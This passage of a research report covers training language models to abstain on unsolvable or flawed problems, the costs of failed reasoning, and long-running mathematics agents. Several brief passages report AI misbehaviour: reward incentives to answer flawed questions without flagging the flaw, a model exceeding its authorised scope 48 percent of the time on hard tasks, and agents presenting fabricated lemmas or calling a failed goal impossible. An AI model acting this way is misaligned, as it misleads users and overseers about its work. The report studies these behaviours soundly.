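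A second language model looks for sentence *k* in the first 1,000 tokens. If it finds none, the last term is zero. This gives models an odd incentive to answer a flawed question without ever mentioning the flaw, which earns 0.5, four times as much as in the last case. A model could also gain by mentioning the flaw later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the reasoning chains got shorter, while the first mention of the flaw stayed where it was or moved earlier.

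They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone, and with one that rewarded accuracy but subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200 (512 for the largest model).

| Training reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
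|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

SURE improved abstention by 14.7 percent on average and shortened chains by 44 percent. The simpler rewards also improved abstention, sometimes by more. On AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, the smaller models abstained on 77 percent of unanswerable questions after SURE training, compared with 84 percent with the length penalty and 85 percent with accuracy alone. SURE's advantage is that it shortens chains considerably while losing few correct answers.

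Here the plain length penalty made the models abstain more, whereas the worked example suggests they would guess more. The training mix probably explains the difference. When three questions in five are unanswerable, an immediate "not enough information" is right 60 percent of the time and uses almost no tokens. A length penalty encourages whichever short response already earns the most reward, which is a guess on ordinary mathematics problems under the usual reward.

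SURE's results also depended on when training stopped. After 100 steps, Phi-4-mini got 92 percent of sound grade-school problems right and abstained on 74 percent of flawed ones. After 200 steps, the figures were 73 and 79 percent. Qwen3-4B got worse at both tasks between steps 20 and 200. In a separate test, the SURE version of Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on 18 percent of answerable questions, which is still high but better than the 33 percent for a probe that interrupts the untrained model.

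### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues move the decision to the start of the chain. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first writes a short block that reviews the information in the question, checks it for gaps and ends with a verdict of answerable or unanswerable. If the verdict is unanswerable, the model has to stop reasoning and abstain. The reward has four parts:

reward = format + consistency + task + length

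The format part rewards the required structure, and the consistency part adds 1 if the model acts on its own verdict. The task part gives 1 for correctly answering a sound question or abstaining on a flawed one, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. The length part applies only to failures and is at most 0.1 in either direction. It rewards shorter responses when the model answers a flawed question and longer ones when it fails to solve a sound question.

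The researchers first fine-tuned two models on 1,091 examples that a language model had written in this format. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise questions. In the table, "ordinary" means reinforcement learning with the task part alone.

| Model | Training | Abstained on flawed questions | Tokens on flawed questions | Correct on sound questions |
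|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Ordinary | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Ordinary | 63.6% | 1,200 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

After this training, both models abstained in over 99 percent of the cases where they had detected the gap, so nearly all the remaining failures were gaps they had missed. Their accuracy on sound questions fell by four to five points, mostly because they now declined to answer 5 to 8 percent of these questions. A prompt that told the untrained models to first check for missing information worked about as well as ordinary training, with abstention rates of 53 and 66 percent.

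### Problems with nothing missing

SURE and Judge-Then-Solve both train models on questions with missing information, which a careful reader can often spot by reading the question. When a problem is beyond the model's ability, the evidence may appear only after thousands of tokens of work, so the model may not be able to tell at the start that it will fail.

Both rewards also work badly on such problems. Under Judge-Then-Solve, a wrong guess at a sound problem earns one point more than an admission, and a long failure earns slightly more than a short one. In SURE, the second model is told to ignore sentences where the reasoning model only says it is stuck. The efficiency term therefore stays at zero when nothing is missing from the problem, so the reward does not penalize futile reasoning.

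One side result suggests that training on flawed questions may still reduce wasted effort on hard ones. Gu and colleagues gave 450 olympiad-level problems to the models with ordinary training. Qwen3's average response fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens, while the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4 to 86.9 percent, a difference of two problems. The researchers counted only solutions, so the model may have been guessing sooner on the problems it didn't solve.

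### Labels from the model's own attempts

A direct approach is to reward the model for admitting defeat on problems it fails. Peng and colleagues compare the share of the model's current attempts that succeed, *β*, with a target, *τ*. When the model says a problem is beyond its capacity, it receives a reward proportional to *τ* − *β*. If the target is 0.5, the admission is rewarded when two of eight attempts succeed and penalized when six do.

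*TIAR* uses a similar quantity as a bonus but adds it to the advantage after GRPO has calculated it. If the bonus were part of the reward, it would raise the group's average on hard problems and so reduce the credit for the few correct attempts. A version that included the bonus in the reward lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The final method, trained on 656 factual questions, abstained better than a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

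*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. Before this training, it measures once how often a version of the model that never abstains answers each question correctly. It bases the reward for abstaining on that success rate, then adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

Training can't reward a model for admitting failure if it never does so. *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using Countdown, a task like the Game of 24 but with three to eight numbers and a changing target. The tested models almost never refused to answer unless prompted to. In training, a correct answer scored 1, an admission 0 and a wrong answer −1. Whenever an attempt failed, the researchers also made a copy, replaced the wrong answer with an apology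 for not solving the problem, and had the model summarise how far it had got. This edited copy scored 0, so the same reasoning scored higher when it ended in an admission than in a wrong answer.

Among the problems each model didn't solve, the share that ended in a wrong answer or endless reasoning fell from 65.5 to 7.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6 to 1.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. But each edited admission follows a complete failed attempt, so this part of the training teaches the model to be honest at the end of its reasoning and gives it no example of stopping halfway.

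The clearest results on hard mathematics come from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Their method, GracefulRL, needs no labels for difficulty. For each problem, it maximises

(1 − *c*) × log P(correct) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong))

where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithms are there to prevent the collapse that Che and colleagues described. As the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls ever more steeply, so the push back towards answering stays strong.

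They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of competition problems with five values of *c*, each tied to a sentence in the prompt such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model answered wrongly 79.1 percent of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9 percent at the most cautious, while its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained at the boldest setting, then at the most cautious it got about 18 problems in 100 right and 9 wrong, and gave up on 73.

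GracefulRL shows that one model can learn several levels of caution, which Mohamadi and colleagues had mostly failed to achieve. The training also carried over to other kinds of questions. On AbstentionBench, a score that combines missed and mistaken abstentions rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest.

Not all of the admissions look well founded. One problem describes a hexagon with equal sides and parallel opposite sides, and asks for the side length given a triangle formed by extending three of the hexagon's sides. The model considered similar triangles, which lead to the answer of 80 in a few lines. It then wrote that it might need theorems it could not recall, and gave up early on a problem it could perhaps have solved.

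None of these rewards depends on when the admission comes. Arora and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which caps wasted effort but doesn't favour stopping at 400 tokens over stopping at 4,000. There is therefore little evidence for a reward that combines the model's own success rate with a penalty for token use, although the worked example suggests that the two should be combined.

### A moving target

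An admission is true only if the model would have failed, which researchers can check by forcing it to answer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports a test that did this by blocking the words that begin an abstention. On tasks where the model would have abstained, 86 percent of the forced answers were wrong, compared with 58 percent over all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the figures were 99 and 85 percent. Most of the admissions were therefore true of that model at that point in its training.

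Training changes what the model can solve, however. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts at the start and six times in eight later, an admission that was reasonable at first becomes over-abstention. A label measured only before training therefore goes out of date. *TIAR* avoids this problem by using the current group of attempts, but its estimates become less reliable as the model abstains more. Suppose the model can solve a problem half the time and abstains in six attempts out of eight. The estimate then rests on two answers, and both will be wrong a quarter of the time. When both are wrong, *TIAR* gives abstention its largest bonus, even though the model could often solve the problem. If the model abstains in all eight attempts, *TIAR* makes no correction.

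Adjusting the reward to the model's progress can also lead the model to stop abstaining. Arora and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to a fraction of the current success rate. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped abstaining by step 260. The 4-billion-parameter model at first abstained on about 30 percent of attempts, then abruptly stopped around step 850, and more than half of its attempts ended in wrong answers.

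Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analysed how a model's improvement interacts with a fixed reward. Suppose an admission earns *b*, a correct answer earns *r*, and the model is right with probability *p* when it answers. Answering is the better choice when

*pr* / *b* > 1

One small Qwen model started with a 0.70 chance (*p*) of answering a grade-school mathematics problem correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and an admission earns 0.75, the model earns more at first by abstaining. If practice would raise *p* to 0.80, it would earn more in the long run by answering. But the more it abstains, the less it practises, so the outcome depends on whether it improves enough before it stops answering.

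Across seven settings, including abstention on these mathematics problems, no run that began with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most of the experiments used a logic task in which the safe option was an unchecked claim instead of an admission. In that task, some runs that began slightly below 1 recovered because the model's checkable answers improved. In a control condition, those answers earned rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving them did not increase the reward. Every control run that began below 1 collapsed.

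Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and cutting the reward once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way still gave the honest verdict at least 67 percent of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent and recovered to at most 47 percent. For abstention, the equivalent would be to give a small reward for "I don't know" early in training and a larger one later, when the problems the model still fails are more likely to be beyond its ability.

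## What failed reasoning costs users and compute budgets

A failed attempt uses up tokens and the user's time, both in waiting for an answer and in checking it. If the user misses the error, they also bear any harm that follows. While the model works, they put off asking someone who could help. Only the tokens are billed, and they are often the smallest of these losses. The value of an early admission depends on how much of this loss it prevents.

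### The token bill

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable general model, and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $40 price for that company's top model. Customers pay the output price for reasoning, even when they can't read it.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to reason about one problem, and new customers should leave room for at least 25,000. The guide also warns that a response can reach its limit before any visible text appears, in which case the customer pays and gets nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, costs $50 per million tokens, so 25,000 tokens cost $1.25. Its longest possible response, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists as 128,000 tokens, costs $6.40.

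Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on translating a logic textbook into machine-checkable form, and the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median success. The ratio was smaller in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which ran AI agents on a single software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. At Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text, that is $1.45 compared with $0.65. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in coding but warns that harder situations may cause both the failure and the extra effort, which the customer pays for in either case.

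Few sources measure what share of spending goes to failures, but it can be calculated from the failure rate and how many tokens a failure uses relative to a success. If one attempt in five fails and a failure uses five times as many tokens as a success, failures account for 56 percent of the tokens. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reported savings imply a share between 24 and 49 percent, depending on the model.

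Researchers disagree about how to report the cost of failed runs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* calculates cost only over completed runs and reports failures separately, because a failed run has no finished work to divide by. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) instead divides the tokens from all attempts by the number of tasks solved. The second method is closer to what a customer pays, and it can reverse the ranking of settings. In one of *ScrambleToolBench*'s comparisons, low effort used the most tokens per solved task, at 13,274, against 9,741 at medium effort and 11,652 at high.

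Retries add to the total. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), researchers forced a small Mistral model to time out and retry. On reasoning goals, each failed attempt used about as much energy as a goal that succeeded on the first try.

### Waiting, checking and harm

Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At about 50 per second, a failed attempt of 25,000 tokens takes a little over eight minutes. Users can shorten such a wait with Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2, which doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. At full speed, that saves five minutes on an eight-minute attempt for an extra dollar, or $12 per hour saved. OpenAI takes 40 percent off some models for customers who can wait up to eight hours.

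*GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence* reports that OpenAI's model took roughly 40 minutes of simulated time per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents use computers. The model scored 72.6 percent. If a user learns five minutes into a 40-minute task that the agent will fail, they have 35 more minutes to get it done some other way.

Checking a model's answers usually costs more than the tokens used to generate them. Anthropic puts the average bill for Claude Code, its coding tool, at around $13 per developer per active day in large companies. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, spending 15 minutes rejecting one plausible wrong answer costs $15, more than the day's tokens.

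Current models still give users many wrong answers to reject. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that on a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same setting guessed on 55 percent. Recalling facts is a different task from long reasoning, so these rates may not apply to mathematics or code.

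An agent that won't give up can also do harm while it keeps trying. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model can apparently learn to stay within its scope when it is stuck, but the test doesn't show whether Astra also admitted that it was stuck.

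### A thousand queries

Suppose a company sends a model 1,000 queries, 200 of which the model cannot solve. It solves the other 800 if it finishes them, using 5,000 tokens each. A full attempt at an unsolvable query takes 25,000 tokens, and an early abstention takes 5,000. Output costs $40 per million tokens. A correct answer is worth $20 to the company after someone has checked it, a wrong answer takes $15 of staff time to reject, and an abstention is worth nothing.

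| Policy | Right | Wrong | Token bill | Hours of waiting | Checking wrong answers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 800 | 200 | $360 | 50 | $3,000 | $12,640 |
| Abstain late | 800 | 0 | $360 | 50 | $0 | $15,640 |
| Abstain early, no mistakes | 800 | 0 | $200 | 28 | $0 | $15,800 |
| Abstain early, giving up 5% of solvable queries | 760 | 0 | $200 | 28 | $0 | $15,000 |

Most of the gain comes from admitting failure at all, which is worth $3,000; admitting it early adds $160. The $3,000 is an underestimate if the check misses some errors. If it misses one wrong answer in twenty and each miss causes $1,000 of damage, never abstaining costs another $10,000.

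The last row is worse than abstaining late, because 40 lost solutions cost $800 and the saved tokens are worth $160. In general, early stopping stops paying when the share of solvable problems it gives up exceeds

*h* × *s* / ((1 − *h*) × *L*)

where *h* is the share of queries that are out of reach, *s* is the saving on each of them, and *L* is the loss when the model gives up on a problem it would have solved. Compared with never abstaining, *s* is $15.80 and early stopping pays up to a false-abstention rate of about 20 percent. Compared with abstaining late, *s* is only $0.80 and the limit is 1 percent. Valuing the waiting time at $12 an hour raises that to 2.7 percent.

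These limits are strict compared with the rates in earlier experiments. The monitors of Zhang and colleagues gave up between 0 and 4 percent of solved questions, and the models that Gu and colleagues trained declined 5 to 8 percent of sound ones. Both would do much better than a model that never abstains, but most would do worse than a hypothetical model that finished every attempt and then reported accurately whether it had succeeded. This comparison favors late abstention, because real models also make mistakes when they judge a finished attempt.

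If the model cannot solve half of the queries, the limits rise from 20 to 79 percent and from 1 to 4 percent. Longer failures also strengthen the case for stopping early, because *s* grows with every token the model would otherwise have used.

### What sets the fallback value

In the example, an abstention has no value, which is right only if nobody else can solve the problem at a reasonable price. Otherwise, an abstention is worth the next solver's chance of success times the value of a solution, minus what that solver charges.

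Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) provides prices for such a handover. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task on the firm's set of benchmarks and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. If a correct answer is worth $20 and Astra can solve half of the problems that a cheaper model abandons, each abstention is worth 0.5 × $20 − $3.26, or $6.74. If a wrong answer costs $15, the cheaper model should then answer only when it is more than 62 percent likely to be right, compared with 43 percent without a handover.

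A handover also makes false abstentions less costly. If Astra reliably solves the problems that the cheaper model wrongly gave up on, each one costs $3.26 instead of $20, and the limit rises from 1 percent to 6 percent.

Sending every query to the cheap model first, and to Astra only if the cheap model abstains, costs less than always using Astra if the cheap model abstains on less than 78 percent of queries. If it abstains on 30 percent, the average cost is $1.70. These figures optimistically assume that the harder queries sent to Astra cost no more than its average query.

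A second model is a good fallback only if it succeeds where the first one fails. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra overall, and models tend to fail on the same questions, so Astra might solve few of the problems that Sol abandons. If solving a problem is worth $20, paying $3.26 for another attempt loses money on average when the chance of success is below 16 percent. A person with different knowledge may be the better choice, though an expert who charges $60 an hour would have to solve the problem within 20 minutes to avoid a loss.

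An abstention is also more useful when it comes early. If the answer is due in an hour, abstaining after five minutes leaves time for a colleague to try, while abstaining after 55 minutes is almost useless.

### Passing the question on

Mohamadi and colleagues tested two kinds of handover on their island puzzles. The first, which they call cascading, uses up to five versions of the same small model per puzzle. The version trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers goes first, and each abstention passes the puzzle to a less cautious version, ending with one trained without any penalty. Cascading got 88.1 percent of the puzzles right and 11.5 percent wrong, using 2.2 queries on average. The no-penalty version alone got about 84 percent right.

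The last version almost never abstains, so it guesses at the puzzles that the earlier versions admitted they could not solve. That suits a user who doesn't much mind errors. But for a user who considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a correct one is good, the cascade scores 0.881 − 10 × 0.115, or −0.27 per puzzle, which is worse than giving no answers. Such a user would do better to end the cascade at a cautious version and accept the remaining abstentions.

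Self-cascading uses a single model and asks it the same question again whenever it abstains, since random sampling may produce an answer on a later try. With up to 64 tries, the version trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5 to 92.5 percent right, and its abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent. Wrong answers rose but stayed below 8 percent. So of the roughly 19 abstentions per hundred puzzles that became answers, about 15 became right answers and four became wrong ones. Retrying is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer is less than about four times as bad as a right one is good.

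Majority voting, which takes the most common of the model's many answers, helped much less with the same 64 tries. It raised that version's score only from 77.5 to 79.5 percent, because a vote among hesitant responses usually ends in "I don't know". It also can't combine proofs or programs, which rarely match word for word.

Mohamadi and colleagues present the five-version cascade as far more efficient than self-cascading, which they report needs 16 to 64 queries for similar accuracy. But those figures are upper limits, while the cascade's 2.2 queries is an average. The self-cascading model answers four puzzles in five on its first try, so with a limit of four tries it uses at most 1.6 queries on average. At that limit, it already beats the model that always answers.

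Self-cascading works here because the model had abstained on many puzzles it could solve. On a problem the model cannot solve, self-cascading uses every attempt. Sixty-four full attempts at $1 each would cost $64, while 64 early abstentions at 20 cents each would cost $12.80. The exact gains may also not carry over to larger models or other kinds of problems.

### What a useful admission contains

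If a model outputs only "No answer", the user knows to look elsewhere, but the next solver has to start from nothing. A better admission includes what the model tried, what it established, what is still missing and what might work.

On Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, for example, the staged Gemini procedure found only that 4,048 tiles are enough. A useful admission would include the 4,048-tile arrangement, which anyone can check, and state that the model has no proof that fewer tiles won't do. It might also suggest a computer search on small grids. On a 4-by-4 grid the same method uses six tiles, but five are enough, so the search would quickly show that the method doesn't always use the fewest tiles. Such a report would add a few hundred tokens, which would cost a cent or two.

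The admission should also make clear which kind of failure occurred, since that determines what the user should do next. It should separate the claims the model checked from those it didn't, or the user will have to check the admission as carefully as an answer.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running count of its remaining tokens so that it can summarise its findings and report progress before the tokens run out.

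There is little direct evidence on how users respond when a model admits it cannot solve a problem. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge their outlines, which is a weak substitute for a person's reaction. The professors who complained to Noam Brown about convincing wrong answers would presumably prefer an honest report. It is unclear whether ordinary users would too, or whether they would switch to a model that always answers.

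### Effort settings and spending caps

Developers let customers control how hard a model works. When Claude Opus 5 launched with a choice of effort levels in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked the feature to business customers' concern about their AI bills. The price differences are large. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) reports that a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle cost 12 cents at high effort, 18 cents at the next level and 89 cents at the maximum.

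| Control | What it does | What happens on a hopeless problem |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Makes the model work more or less on every request | Nothing forces it to stop |
| Maximum output tokens | Cuts off a single response | The customer pays, possibly for no visible text |
| Task budget (Anthropic) | Shows the model a countdown, without enforcing it | The model should wrap up and report its progress |
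| Session budget (Anthropic) | Caps the cost of a whole session | The session pauses until the customer changes the cap |

More effort doesn't reliably improve results. Anthropic's *Effort* advises customers to start Fable 5.2 at high, the middle of five levels, because the maximum often brings "only a small gain". In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, raising effort from low to high helped five of ten models, made no difference to four and hurt one. That one was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell from 13.5 to 3.0 percent because repetitive reasoning used up the 20 steps it was allowed.

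A model running at lower effort can admit sooner that it is stuck, or at least ask for help sooner. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude at lower effort is more likely to ask the user for context than to spend tokens working it out. That helps when information is missing, but when the problem is just hard, low effort may lead the model to give up on something it could have solved. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini at low effort quit early in every episode it failed.

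None of these controls depends on whether the model is likely to succeed. A task budget comes closest because it prompts the model to compare the remaining work with the tokens left. Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the task can make Claude decline the task or stop early, and advises customers who see this to raise the budget. It suggests starting near the 99th percentile of the tokens that tasks normally use. A budget that large would interrupt only the longest attempts, so most hopeless ones would continue uninterrupted.

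A hard cap is still useful for agents that nobody is watching. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's session caps, gives the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

### Who pays for failed reasoning

When the provider bills by the token, the customer pays for failures at the same rate as for successes. In the thousand-query example, early abstention would cut the provider's revenue from $360 to $200, so the provider has a short-term reason not to offer it. This incentive doesn't show that any provider lengthens reasoning on purpose.

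Competition pushes the other way, because Artificial Analysis publishes each model's cost per task and developers advertise theirs. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again promised better results with fewer output tokens. But a model can lower its cost per task by guessing quickly. Cost per solved task would expose this, as long as the answers can be checked.

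Flat-fee subscriptions reverse the incentive. The provider pays for any extra computation, so it gains from stopping the model early, even when the model would have succeeded, and the user may never find out. Usage limits shift some of the burden back to users, who may run out of allowance on a problem the model can't solve.

Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends that companies judge AI by its cost per outcome instead of by tokens used. If providers charged by outcome, they would bear the cost of failed attempts and have good reason to detect them early. They would also have reason to turn away hard problems, and they and their customers would need to agree on what counts as solved.

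## Searches that last hours or days

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search or a proof checker, over many steps. One task can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, so giving up late wastes far more than it does in a single chain of thought. An agent can also get better evidence about whether it will succeed, because its tools show whether individual steps worked. Several well-documented searches of this kind come from research mathematics.

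### Returning "No solution found"

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten problems on February 5, 2026, and the solutions eight days later. The researchers took the problems from their own unpublished work and had a proof of about five pages or less for each. They gave many of the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, allowing one attempt and no follow-up, and the models struggled.

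Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied the mathematicians' comments on these attempts. The models had written long, neatly typeset but wrong proofs instead of admitting that they were stuck. Some proofs cited lemmas that don't exist, and some solved an easier problem. In others, each step was right but the model hadn't checked that the steps fitted together. Others presented an unproved claim as common knowledge. One proof rested on a false claim that the model called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

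Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write eight proofs for three of the problems. None was correct, and all eight relied on at least one unjustified claim. Such a claim may mark the step the model could not do, so it could be a useful sign of failure in text that otherwise sounds confident. But these claims are hard to detect automatically. A search for phrases such as "well-known", followed by a second model's judgment, caught them in only four of the eight proofs.

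Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia can finish without returning an answer. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes its three parts, which all run on Gemini 3 Deep Think. A generator writes a solution, and a verifier marks it as complete, fixable or critically flawed. A reviser repairs a fixable solution and sends it back to the verifier. If the flaw is critical, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or when the agent has made a set number of model calls. Neither stopping condition depends on an estimate of whether another round is worthwhile.

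In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on the ten problems. Both produced solutions to the same six and returned none for the other four. Sometimes the agent wrote "No solution found", and sometimes it reached the time limit without output. A final check also rejected one version's proof for one of the four.

For each of the six problems, most of the experts consulted judged at least one solution correct, although two of the seven who read problem 8 disagreed. Of the two versions, one answered four of the six problems correctly and the other five, and the team used its own expertise to choose between their answers. Without that help, a mathematician would have had to read 12 proofs, three of them wrong. By comparison, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports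 that OpenAI posted responses to all ten problems and that five appeared correct.

Feng, Jung and colleagues argue that experts have little time to check proofs, and suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable. They didn't measure the time saved, but their test allows a rough estimate. The six solved problems took 24 expert assessments, or four each, so four more wrong proofs might have taken another 16.

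Reliable verification matters even more when successes are rare. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If its verifier wrongly accepted one in a hundred failed attempts, Aletheia would return about seven false proofs along with the four correct ones.

### Patching one flaw

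*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports on a formal benchmark of four systems, in which ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best. In ProofCouncil, an author model writes and revises a proof while a critic model looks for gaps (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026). The system stops when the critic accepts the proof or when it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time. Like Aletheia, it has no rule for stopping when its chance of success is low.

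Before the benchmark, they ran ProofCouncil on 33 open problems at a cost of about $213 each. The researchers who had supplied the problems reviewed 21 of the results:

| Researchers' verdict | Results |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem by mistake | 2 |

Each confirmed solution in this group therefore cost about $900. Some researchers found that the output from failed attempts narrowed the search for future work.

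ProofCouncil often got stuck on one flaw and patched it repeatedly without getting closer to a full proof, according to GPT-5.5 Pro's reading of the logs. Schmitt and colleagues treat that reading with caution. They suggest running several author-critic pairs in parallel to explore different strategies, though this would cost much more.

A critic that has reviewed many drafts of a proof can also become a poor judge of it. On problem 10 of the benchmark, the critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted seven versions that a critic without that memory rejected. The human referees also found the proof incomplete. A developer who wants to know whether a search is making progress should therefore ask a model that has not taken part in it.

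But repeated rejection doesn't prove that a search has failed. On problem 3, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. A system that gave up after several rejections would have discarded this proof.

ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem on the benchmark, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, and solved two more of the nine problems that the researchers analysed. Across those nine problems, the extra spending came to about $1,500 for each additional solution.

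### Dropping ideas too soon

Agents can abandon an idea too early and still persist too long with the project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The graders rejected both papers the agents wrote.

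Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had to design a detector for changes in the data a model receives. It rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and never tried another. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

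A failed test is strong evidence against an idea only if a sound idea would probably have passed. The agents treated quick tests as though they were thorough ones. Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and unsound ideas always fail. If a sound idea passes a quick test only 30 percent of the time, one failure lowers the chance that the idea is sound to 41 percent. If a sound idea passes a thorough test 90 percent of the time, one failure lowers that chance to 9 percent.

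Yet the agents never restarted the projects. Their own reviewer, a model that saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the task required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain, which may explain why one agent claimed that what it had failed to do was impossible.

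The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes but spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. But the agents had ample time and money, so a larger budget would probably not have fixed these failures.

A similar mistake can occur within a single chain of thought. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. On hard problems, reasoning models often switched away from promising approaches too early, and discouraging these switches improved accuracy. A long list of abandoned approaches may therefore mean that the model cannot solve the problem, or that it pursued none of them far enough. Before it abstains, the model could return to the most promising one.

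### How the odds change by the hour

A developer deciding when to stop a search needs to know how often searches that have run that long still succeed. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides these figures for two agents, M2F and Aristotle. Both agents attempted the same 200 textbook problems in applied mathematics, with a limit of eight hours on each problem. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

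The researchers counted the runs that ended in each period and how many of them produced a valid proof. The table uses these counts to show how likely the runs still going at each point were to produce one.

| Time spent | M2F runs still going | Solved later | Aristotle runs still going | Solved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 143 (72%) | 200 | 125 (63%) |
| 30 minutes | 93 | 41 (44%) | 161 | 88 (55%) |
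| 1 hour | 76 | 24 (32%) | 119 | 53 (45%) |
| 2 hours | 58 | 9 (16%) | 84 | 27 (32%) |
| 4 hours | 46 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 9 (17%) |

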